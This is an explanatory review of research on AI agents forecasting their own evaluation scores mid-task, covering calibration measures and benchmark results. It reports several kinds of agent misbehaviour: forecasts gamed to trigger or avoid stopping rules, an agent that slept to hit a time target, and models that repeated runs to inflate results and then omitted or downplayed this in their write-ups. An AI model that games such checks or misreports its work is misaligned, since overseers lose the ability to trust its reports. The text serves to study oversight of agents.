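# When AI agents forecast their own evaluation scores mid-task

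## What a mid-task score forecast is and how it can be used

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a terminal or code editor and reading their output before taking the next step. A run is one attempt at a task. At the end of a run, an evaluation that the agent does not control usually gives the work a final score, which may be a pass or fail or a mark on a scale. In a score forecast, the agent states before the run ends what final score it expects or how likely it is to pass.

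For example, an agent might be given a working program and its user documentation, but not its source code, and asked to write new code that behaves the same way. When the agent finishes, the evaluator runs hidden tests, and the final score is the percentage that the new program passes. Halfway through the task, someone asks the agent what score it expects, and it answers 80.

Real benchmarks look much like this. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 such tasks, ranging from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter, and the median task has 770 hidden tests. The agent can run the original program as often as it likes and compare the output with its own, but it never sees the tests. *MirrorCode*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sets similar tasks with much larger budgets. A single run on one of its largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600,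 so a warning on day nine that the score was likely to be low would be useful.

One hypothesis is that asking for a forecast prompts useful correction. To arrive at 80, the agent has to consider which features it hasn't tested, and if it notices that the program's date handling is unfinished, it can spend the second half of the run on that. A person who reads the forecast can also step in and redirect the work. The rival hypothesis is that the forecast becomes a target. The agent might inflate it to look competent, lowball it so that the result compares well, or stop once the program seems good enough for an 80. Both effects could occur in the same agent, and much depends on how the forecast is used.

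### Four uses of a forecast

The simplest use of a forecast is to log it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate instance of the same model read the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a coding agent's steps and state a probability of success. The working agent never saw the forecast and it wasn't used for anything, so there was no advantage in overstating or understating it. A logged forecast is therefore the cleanest evidence of how well a model can forecast, although it doesn't help the run being forecast. Asking can still disturb the work if the question goes into the agent's own conversation. In *AgentTime*, a benchmark of whether agents can predict and control their running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) first asked for the estimate in the same turn as the task, but later moved the question to a separate session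 because asking could change how long the agent worked.

A forecast can also stay in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents write a confidence figure for each action, rather than for a final score, along with a short explanation. Both stayed in the record for later steps. No rule blocked any action, but the written doubts were meant to steer later steps away from firm commitments and towards gathering information. In the running example, "about 80, date handling untested" reminds the agent what to fix, while "80" alone gives it little more than a number to be consistent with. Because a language model continues the text in front of it, it may plausibly follow a confident forecast by explaining away the next failed check.

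A rule can use the forecast to make the agent reflect or restart, to end the run, or to call in a human. Zhang and colleagues also tested such a rule. When confidence fell below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, the agent dropped its proposed action and generated alternatives that addressed the concern it had stated. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a predictor that monitors a benchmark run, stops it once its confidence in the result is high enough, and records the prediction in place of the true score. Kaddour and colleagues suggest stopping the run or calling in a human when estimates fall, if the estimates prove reliable.

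Rules that act on a forecast give the agent an incentive to favor some answers over others. If any forecast under 50 ends the run, an agent disposed to finish its task is better off forecasting 60, even if it expects a lower score. If a low forecast gives the agent extra time or a second attempt, the incentive is to forecast lower. These incentives matter only if the agent's instructions mention the rule or the agent has trained under it.

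The remaining use is to let the forecast affect the agent's reward, the number that reinforcement learning uses to make some behaviors more common and others rarer. The agent doesn't need to know about this, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. Which behavior gets reinforced depends on how the reward is designed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating, at each step, a confidence close to the eventual outcome. That encourages good forecasting and, to some degree, outcomes that are easy to forecast. A reward for high or rising forecasts would encourage such forecasts whether or not the program works.

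Developers can collect forecasts for one of these uses and later put them to another. If they use a log of forecasts to choose which runs to train on, the forecasts become part of the reward, even though the agent saw only a neutral question when it made them.

### Forecasts, goals and grades

Suppose a half-finished run were copied a thousand times and every copy continued to the end. The ideal forecast of the final score would be the average score across the copies, and the ideal forecast of the chance of passing would be the share of copies that passed. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, define the value of an unfinished coding run as the probability that the finished work passes, given the task and everything that has happened so far. That probability depends on how the agent will act in the rest of the run, so an agent that tends to give up early should account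 for that in its forecast.

The idea goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they trained models to estimate from a question alone, before proposing an answer, how likely they were to get it right. They called this estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know". Kaddour and colleagues extended it to "P(IS)", the probability that "I succeed", which covers a whole run of many steps.

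A forecast and a goal can contain the same number, but a result that differs from it means the prediction was wrong in the first case and the work missed its target in the second. *AgentTime* offers a close parallel, with time instead of scores. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a task would take, the estimates were mostly too high. When they told agents to work for a set time, the model GPT-6 Astra ended 63 percent of its runs within 5 percent of the request. Yet in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they reviewed and could classify, the model had appeared to finish the task and then slept. It was controlling the time, not predicting it, and a score forecast that had become a goal could look just as accurate from outside.

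Confidence that the current step is correct also differs from a forecast of the final score. The agent in the running example may be rightly confident that it has just written a sound command-line parser, but not yet have written the hardest part of the program. Hathidara adds that long tasks allow many valid routes, so what counts as a correct step is often poorly defined, unlike what counts as passing at the end.

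In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed a judge model complete records of simulated household tasks, with the outcome labels hidden, and asked it two questions about each action. When asked whether the task would succeed after the action, the model gave an average score of 0.63 to actions that completed a subgoal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the action had helped, it gave 0.66 and 0.30. All actions in a run share the same outcome, so a forecast of that outcome offers little guidance on which step to redo.

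A mid-task forecast also differs from a grade for finished work. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) concerns models that predict the score a judge will give an answer they have already written, so only the judge's view is uncertain. Midway through a run, the remaining work is uncertain too, and the forecast may change how the agent does it.

### Measuring the quality of a forecast

The table shows an invented example in which the evaluator counts a score of 95 or more as a pass, and the agent states its chance of passing halfway through each of five runs. The fourth column shows each forecast lowered by 44 percentage points, and the last column shows the base rate, the overall share of runs that passed, as the forecast for every run.

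| Run | Result | Agent's forecast | Forecast lowered by 44 points | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 95% | 51% | 40% |
| B | fail | 90% | 46% | 40% |
| C | pass | 85% | 41% | 40% |
| D | fail | 80% | 36% | 40% |
| E | fail | 70% | 26% | 40% |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error | | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the runs given a 70 percent chance pass. The agent's forecasts average 84 percent, but only 40 percent of the runs passed, so the agent is badly overconfident. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting the forecasts into bins (here ten points wide), taking the gap between the average forecast and the pass rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighting each by the number of runs in the bin. The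 result is rough with so few runs. The lowered forecasts have an error of 0.25 even though their average matches the pass rate exactly, because each bin holds only one or two runs.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank runs that pass above runs that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two passes and three failures here make six pairs, and the agent ranked five of them correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.83. It got one pair wrong because run C, which passed, had a lower forecast than run B, which failed. Lowering every forecast by the same amount wouldn't change AUROC, because the order would stay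 the same.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), averaged over runs. Lower is better. An agent that always said 50 percent would get 0.25, so the agent in the table did worse, at 0.39. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) cautions that the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so it is unsuitable for measuring either alone. In the table, the improvement from 0.39 to 0.20 comes entirely from calibration.

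The base-rate column shows the opposite fault. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score beats the agent's own, but it gives every run the same forecast, so an overseer with time to inspect two of the five could not use it to choose between them. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that the best constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but may not discriminate at all. A forecast should therefore beat the base rate before anyone treats it as self-knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) applies this standard in its "skill" score, which is zero for a model that does no better than the best dummy predictor. Without that correction, a model could earn a raw score of 0.95 on one kind of question by always predicting "No flip".

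Real forecasts can also be far too high and still rank attempts usefully. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models long engineering tasks, with eight attempts at each, and asked every model to forecast each attempt's hidden score from its log. The forecasts were too high by 21 points on average, but picking the attempt with the highest forecast recovered 41 percent of the gain from always picking the best attempt instead of a random one. Picking by the score on the practice cases that came with the task recovered 50 percent.

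Whether such a forecast is good enough depends on the decision. Yao and colleagues note that, for choosing which unfinished run to continue, scores need only put the runs in the right order. Deciding whether a run will reach a score of 75 also requires the forecast value to be accurate. A forecast of 80 that is 21 points too high would lead to the wrong decision unless someone corrected it first.

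AUROC needs care when forecasts are made mid-run. Hathidara points out that forecasts can get a high AUROC because some tasks are easier than others, because the run is close to its end, or because this attempt is going well, and a single pooled AUROC mixes all three. In recordings from three simulated environments, a predictor that knew only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In two of the three environments, it beat the confidence that Hathidara had trained the agent to state.

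The running example has the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that models broadly agree on which programs are hard to rebuild, so an agent could rank its runs well by forecasting 90 for a small utility and 30 for a large video toolkit, even if it couldn't tell which of two attempts at the toolkit was better. Comparing successes with failures on the same task, at the same step, controls for difficulty and timing.

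### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score qualifies, and the proof is short. Let *p* be the agent's true belief that the run will pass, and *q* the probability it states. Its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term of the last line depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. An agent that believes 40 percent but says 90 percent adds 0.25 to its expected score, where lower is better. Likewise, for forecasts on the scale from 0 to 100, the expected squared error is smallest when the agent states the average of the possible scores, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

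Other rules that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. The expected penalty would then be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is above one half, this falls as *q* rises, so an agent that believed 60 percent would do best to forecast 100 percent.

The proof assumes that the forecaster cannot affect *p*. That is safe for someone forecasting rain, but an agent halfway through its own task can affect the outcome. It could bring the leftover term *p*(1 − *p*) to zero by making success certain, but also by making failure certain and forecasting it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this worry for models that answer single questions.

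## How accurate agents' forecasts are at each stage of a task

Language models not trained to forecast usually overestimate their results, whether they forecast before, during or after the task. Their ability to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail varies much more. In some experiments, forecasts made halfway through a run were no better than chance, while in others they were good enough to help choose which runs to check. These findings differ partly because the experiments used different tasks, forecasters and questions.

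### Before the work starts

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published forecasts for all three stages of the same 100 coding tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, with each change involving an average of 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 22 percent. Before the work began, a separate instance of each model read the task and the existing code, but could not run or edit the code, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed.

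The estimates averaged 70 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64 percent for Opus 4.5 and 99 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini gave nearly every task nearly the same estimate, so its forecasts were almost useless for comparing tasks. The other two models ranked tasks somewhat better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64. But their Brier scores were 0.33 and 0.34, worse than the 0.23 and 0.20 they would have received by forecasting their overall pass rates for every task. Another model's forecast would rarely have exposed the errors. If any forecast above 50 percent counts as predicting a pass, all three models made the same prediction on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

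Barkan, Black and Sourbut, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), found the same bias on 1,140 short Python tasks, where every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate. Most models still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable models made better forecasts only within the Claude family.

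They also measured how much overconfidence reduces a model's earnings when it acts on its own forecast. Each model received a series of nine contract offers, each for one Python task. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for working code and lost a dollar for code that failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50 percent chance of solving each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would refusing every one. A model with perfect foresight would accept half of them and average 50 cents per offer. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the model's context, so it could learn from them. The researchers ran 512 such series.

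By the ninth contract, every model still forecast an average success rate above 50 percent. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but it began accepting only about half the contracts from the fifth one onwards, and its profits rose. It was already somewhat able to tell which tasks it could solve, and it did not get better at this, but it had earned little from that ability while it accepted too many contracts.

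The models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. That suggests the stated probabilities reflect something that guides a model's choices, and that the poor results came mainly from those probabilities being too high. One limitation is that the researchers had to turn off the hidden reasoning some models do before answering, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before making its forecast.

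### During coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues next had the separate instance forecast from partial logs of the same SWE-bench Pro runs. In the table of results, a positive gap means the average forecast was above the pass rate.

| Model and pass rate | Share of steps seen | Average forecast | Gap (points) | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 25% | 67% | +32 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
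| | 50% | 63% | +28 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| | 75% | 47% | +12 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 25% | 87% | +65 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| | 50% | 80% | +58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | 75% | 67% | +45 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 25% | 58% | +31 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| | 50% | 37% | +10 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 17% | −10 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

All three models became less confident as they saw more of the run. Forecasts fell in 71 percent of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97 percent of Opus 4.5's. The average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within about 5 points of each other throughout, so a falling forecast was not a useful warning of failure. Opus 4.5's forecasts fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38.

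Calibration still improved, because most runs failed and lower forecasts were closer to the truth. Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would have had much the same effect. By the last checkpoint, Opus 4.5 had lowered its forecasts so much that it was underconfident. A rule that called in a human whenever the model's forecast fell below 30 would probably have been triggered in most runs by then, including most of the successful ones.

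Gemini's midpoint AUROC of 0.64 may not be a real exception, because it is based on only 22 successes. Kaddour and colleagues gave no margins of error for the mid-run figures, but the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before the work ran from 0.50 to 0.75. An interval that wide around 0.64 would reach down to about 0.5, which is chance level. With that much uncertainty, the study also can't rule out that the other two models' midpoint forecasts had modest value.

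These forecasts also came from a reader of the log. After every tool call, Barkan and colleagues instead asked the model doing the task to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of repairs to real software.

The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose during a run, quickly in runs that would succeed and more slowly in runs that would fail. This initially raised AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate the two groups. Confidence in the failing runs then caught up, and AUROC fell below its starting point. Early forecasts from these models were therefore more informative than later ones, although several of the models improved again when asked to review the submitted answer. Only four of the ten models ranked their runs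 significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

It isn't clear why confidence fell in one experiment and rose in the other. The models and tasks differed, and a model may give lower forecasts when reading another agent's log than when explaining its own work. Kaddour and colleagues also prompted the model reading the log to look for signs of confusion. In both experiments, much of the change in forecasts was unrelated to how the run would end. A drop from 70 to 50 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far forecasts usually drop by that stage.

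### During research tasks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tracked confidence through longer runs, in which agents searched the web to answer difficult questions. The 646 questions came from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose answers take persistent searching to find; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Five open models made eight attempts at each question, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The models were Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

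Averaged over fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, AUROC was no higher than 0.60 at the midpoint of the task. It was still below 0.70 at 90 percent of the way through, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words did worse than stated confidence throughout. Combining all the measures in a trained classifier didn't help.

Midpoint confidence averaged 77 percent, but only 31 percent of the runs succeeded. These figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't establish that the agents were severely overconfident. In the main experiment, the agents estimated how likely their next action was to turn up relevant information, not how likely they were to answer the question correctly.

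Li and colleagues also asked one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, two questions about reaching the correct final answer on the two BrowseComp sets. AUROC was again weak early on and rose sharply near the end. But both questions asked for the chance of success if the agent continued along its current path. A forecast of the final score would also account for the chance that the agent drops that path and finds a better one. The results are therefore good evidence that confidence in the current approach is a poor guide to the final result, but weaker evidence that agents couldn't forecast the result if asked directly.

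### Why confidence becomes informative so late

Li and colleagues' explanation centers on the difference between the current path and the whole run. They observed that research agents keep abandoning one line of search for another, which they call path switching. Their example is a BrowseComp question whose answer is Francis L. Bartels. The clues are that he was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

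| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel winners among former students of Mfantsipim School | 90% |
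| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% |

The agent's confidence was lowest one step before it found the right person. Its first two confidence figures were for a search it soon gave up, so they had little bearing on the outcome. A rule that ended the run when confidence fell below 60 would have stopped the agent before it reached the correct answer.

The researchers counted such switches by searching the logs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, 87 percent of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches in 200 runs that the researchers had labeled by hand.

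They then lined up the runs by their last detected switch. In the five steps before that switch, confidence had almost no correlation with whether the final answer was correct. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and worse forecasts, so they repeated the comparison separately for hard, medium and easy questions, using GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. AUROC rose after the last switch in every group, including from 0.49 to 0.74 on the hard questions.

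This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody can tell which switch is the last until the run is over, and the steps after it are closer to the end than the steps before it. The agent has more evidence by then, so its confidence might have become more informative even without a switch.

Halfway through BrowseComp tasks, GLM-4.7's logs already contained signs of trouble that its confidence did not reflect until late in the run. In a small additional experiment, another model, GLM-5.1, read the partial logs and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68 at the midpoint, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence predicted the outcome better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's warnings.

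If early confidence is uninformative because agents often change course, forecasts should be better on tasks where changing course is harder. A web search changes nothing, so an agent can drop one idea and start on another, losing only the time spent. A coding agent that has rewritten half a program must build on those changes or undo them. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The table compares each model's AUROC on TerminalBench with its average on the three research benchmarks.

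| Model | Tasks | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| | TerminalBench | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| | TerminalBench | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| | TerminalBench | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

All three models' forecasts were more accurate on TerminalBench at every point before the end, with midpoint AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. The models also changed approach less often there, switching in half of the runs and averaging about two switches per run.

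Other differences between the tasks could explain the result. A failed command usually produces an error message, whereas a poorly chosen search may still return plausible pages. TerminalBench tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which by itself would raise AUROC. Coding alone isn't enough to make midpoint forecasts accurate, since the midpoint AUROCs on SWE-bench Pro were only 0.51 to 0.64. The TerminalBench results are the most encouraging evidence for midpoint forecasts by untrained agents, but they come from three models and 89 tasks.

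### Forecasting whether the budget will last

An agent can also fail by running out of time, money or computation. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) covers forecasts of how much of these an agent will need. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish the task. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. Because the questions came after the run was over, they couldn't affect it.

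The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each model attempted four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, software repairs from SWE-bench, and managing the stock of a simulated warehouse. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the forecast range was more often too low than too high at every stage of the run.

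The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was used. That figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when a warning comes too late to be much help to an overseer trying to rescue it.

Across all the combinations, Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between success at the task and the quality of the forecasts. On SWE-bench, for example, Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks, at 72 percent, but its forecast ranges contained the true remaining cost only 30 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58 percent, and its ranges contained the true cost 44 percent of the time. Seeing more of the run didn't reliably improve the forecasts. It improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of feasibility on the puzzles but made Qwen3-235B's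 worse on SWE-bench.

Still, late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens (the units of text that models process) spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This rule can work with fairly poor forecasts because a single "impossible" at any turn ends the run, and the models rarely gave that answer in runs that went on to succeed.

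### After the work is finished

For research questions, forecasts were most accurate once the work was done and only the evaluation was left, with a final AUROC of 0.85. For SWE-bench Pro, the separate instances in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment reviewed the finished code, and their estimates averaged 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 61 percent for Opus 4.5. AUROC was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 respectively, lower for each model than before any work had started. The margins of error are too wide to say that reviewing finished code makes forecasts worse, but it didn't noticeably improve them.

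One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before work began, the model forecast a 45 percent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, which was that the agent would need the exact name of an internal browser setting and could not look it up. The finished code looked sensible, and after reading it the reviewer put the chance of success at 82 percent, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task hard, and an instruction to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence.

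The difference between research and coding may be due to what the agent can check. Once the research agent had found Bartels, it could compare his life with each clue in the question. The code reviewers could read the program but not run it, and the tests that decided the result were hidden. On TerminalBench, where agents can run commands and see the results, AUROC at the end was between 0.79 and 0.87.

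Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 with a standard statistical correction based on actual results, but such a correction doesn't improve the ranking.

### Numeric self-scores on ProgramBench

In the experiments so far, agents made forecasts about passing or failing, the next step, or cost. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 post about the AgentTime project, comes closest to a forecast of a numeric score. Agents rebuilt programs from *ProgramBench* and then rated their own work from 0 to 100, without access to the hidden tests. These ratings came at the end, so they are not mid-task forecasts.

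In the first experiment, programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed an average of 65 and 61 percent of the tests, respectively. Both models overrated themselves by about 20 points. Their ratings had little to do with how well they did on each task, and they gave high scores even to failed programs.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a similar question in a separate turn after finishing. Opus 5's programs passed 97 percent of the tests on average, and it underestimated its scores by 11 to 15 points. For example, it estimated 86 for two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs averaged 82 percent, and it overestimated its scores by 7 points.

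These averages look much better than those of the earlier models, but they hide large errors on some programs. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast scores in the mid-90s for several programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Both models forecast around 70 for the PHP interpreter, one of the largest tasks, but the actual scores were 7 and 14.5. Forecasts of 70 reflected some of the problems with the work, but would still lead a project manager to expect a program that mostly worked.

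Opus 5's low ratings are also not evidence of accurate self-doubt. Its average score was 97, so it had almost no room to overrate itself on most tasks. Habitually answering in the mid-80s would produce the same average error, and always answering 97 would have come closer on most of its runs. On the PHP task, where doubt was justified, it rated itself far too high.

The wording of the question may also explain part of the error. Agents had to answer "How well did you do?" on a scale from 0 to 100, but the question didn't define the number as the percentage of hidden tests passed. An agent that meant 86 as a grade for good but imperfect work might have given a different number if asked for that percentage.

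### Overstated reports and preference for own work

The errors described so far could all be honest misjudgments. An Epoch AI experiment shows that an agent may also report a better result than its own reasoning supports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to try to invent a new method for training language models. The benchmark for success was a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

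After adjusting for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's method brought no real gain. Both models reported inflated results because they had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Both acknowledged in their logs that this would make the results look better than they were. Fable 5 described the repeats in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out.

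Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the cause, an overseer who read only the write-ups would have missed information in the logs. The same could happen with a score forecast, particularly if the agent has spent a long time pursuing a high score and the forecast appears in the same report as its results.

Some agents may also judge their own work more leniently than another model's. Kaddour and colleagues had two of their models review each other's code on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code an average 74 percent chance of passing and Gemini 3 Pro's code 51 percent. Some of that gap may have been fair, since GPT-5.2-Codex completed more tasks overall. Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite, giving its own code 72 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex's code 91 percent. Both models were overconfident about each other's code as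 well as their own, so favoritism can't be the main reason their forecasts were too high.

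## Wording the question and choosing who answers it

Some errors in agents' forecasts may come from how the question is worded. For example, researchers asked the ProgramBench agents for a score from 0 to 100 without defining it. A designer has to decide what to ask for, who should answer, how to frame the request and what information to supply. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from short questions or finished runs, so applying it to mid-task forecasts takes some extrapolation.

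### What to forecast

Asking for the probability of a pass works for evaluations scored as pass or fail, as long as the question defines a pass. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) includes a sample prompt for judging customer-service agents that counts partial completion, skipped confirmations and unrequested actions as failure. Without such a definition, a model might answer 90 percent because it expects the agent to complete 90 percent of the task. In another of the paper's prompts, the model gives a yes-or-no guess and the probability that the guess is right, so the designer must convert "No, 80 percent" into a 20 percent chance of success.

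If the evaluation gives a mark on a scale, the question should ask for a number on that scale, such as the percentage of hidden tests that the finished program will pass. A single number doesn't show how uncertain the agent is, because an agent that is sure of scoring about 50 should give the same answer as one that thinks 0 and 100 are equally likely. Asking for a range would distinguish them, but the ranges need to be checked. If the agent says its ranges should contain the score 80 percent of the time, the designer can count how often they do.

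An agent can also state its confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a ten-point band of probability. The bands define what "likely" means, but a scale with few steps can lose information. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model answer each question 16 times and took a vote. Accuracy was 73 percent when every vote counted equally, 75 percent when votes were weighted by confidence on a three-level scale, and 78 percent when the scale ran from 0 to 10.

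The question can also be asked separately for each part of the work. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tried this on finished runs in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*. A model first breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into narrower claims that must all be true, for example that the reported bug is gone and that the fix created no new ones. It then attaches evidence from the log to each claim and marks whether that evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. Separate model calls assign each claim a probability, and the forecast is the product of these probabilities.

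King and colleagues compared three versions of the method on 495 runs, with the open model Qwen-3.8 27B as forecaster. Expected calibration error was 0.38 when the prompt only described this way of reasoning, and 0.35 when the model wrote out the claims and evidence but then gave one overall figure. Scoring each claim and multiplying the scores reduced the error to 0.10. Ranking did not improve in the same way; the AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.73, 0.61 and 0.68. In the main experiment, the effect on ranking depended on the forecaster. Compared with asking only for a probability, the full method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC on all three benchmarks. It lowered Qwen's from 0.66 to 0.57 on software repairs and made little difference on the other two.

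Multiplying the probabilities of five claims, each at 90 percent, gives a forecast of 59 percent. Multiplication lowers forecasts this way whatever the evidence, which alone improves an overconfident model's forecasts, although King and colleagues report that their gains held up after a standard recalibration. The product is correct only if the claims fail independently. If one misunderstanding would break all five, the true chance of success could be close to 90 percent.

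For a percentage score, the agent should instead take a weighted average of its forecasts for the parts. Suppose the parser accounts for 30 percent of the hidden tests, date handling for 20 percent and everything else for 50 percent, and the agent expects to pass 95, 40 and 85 percent of the tests in those groups, respectively. The forecast is 0.3 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 85 = 79. This calculation is valid even if the parts tend to fail together, and the separate estimates show that date handling needs attention. However, the agent has to guess what share of the hidden tests covers each part.

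### Who answers

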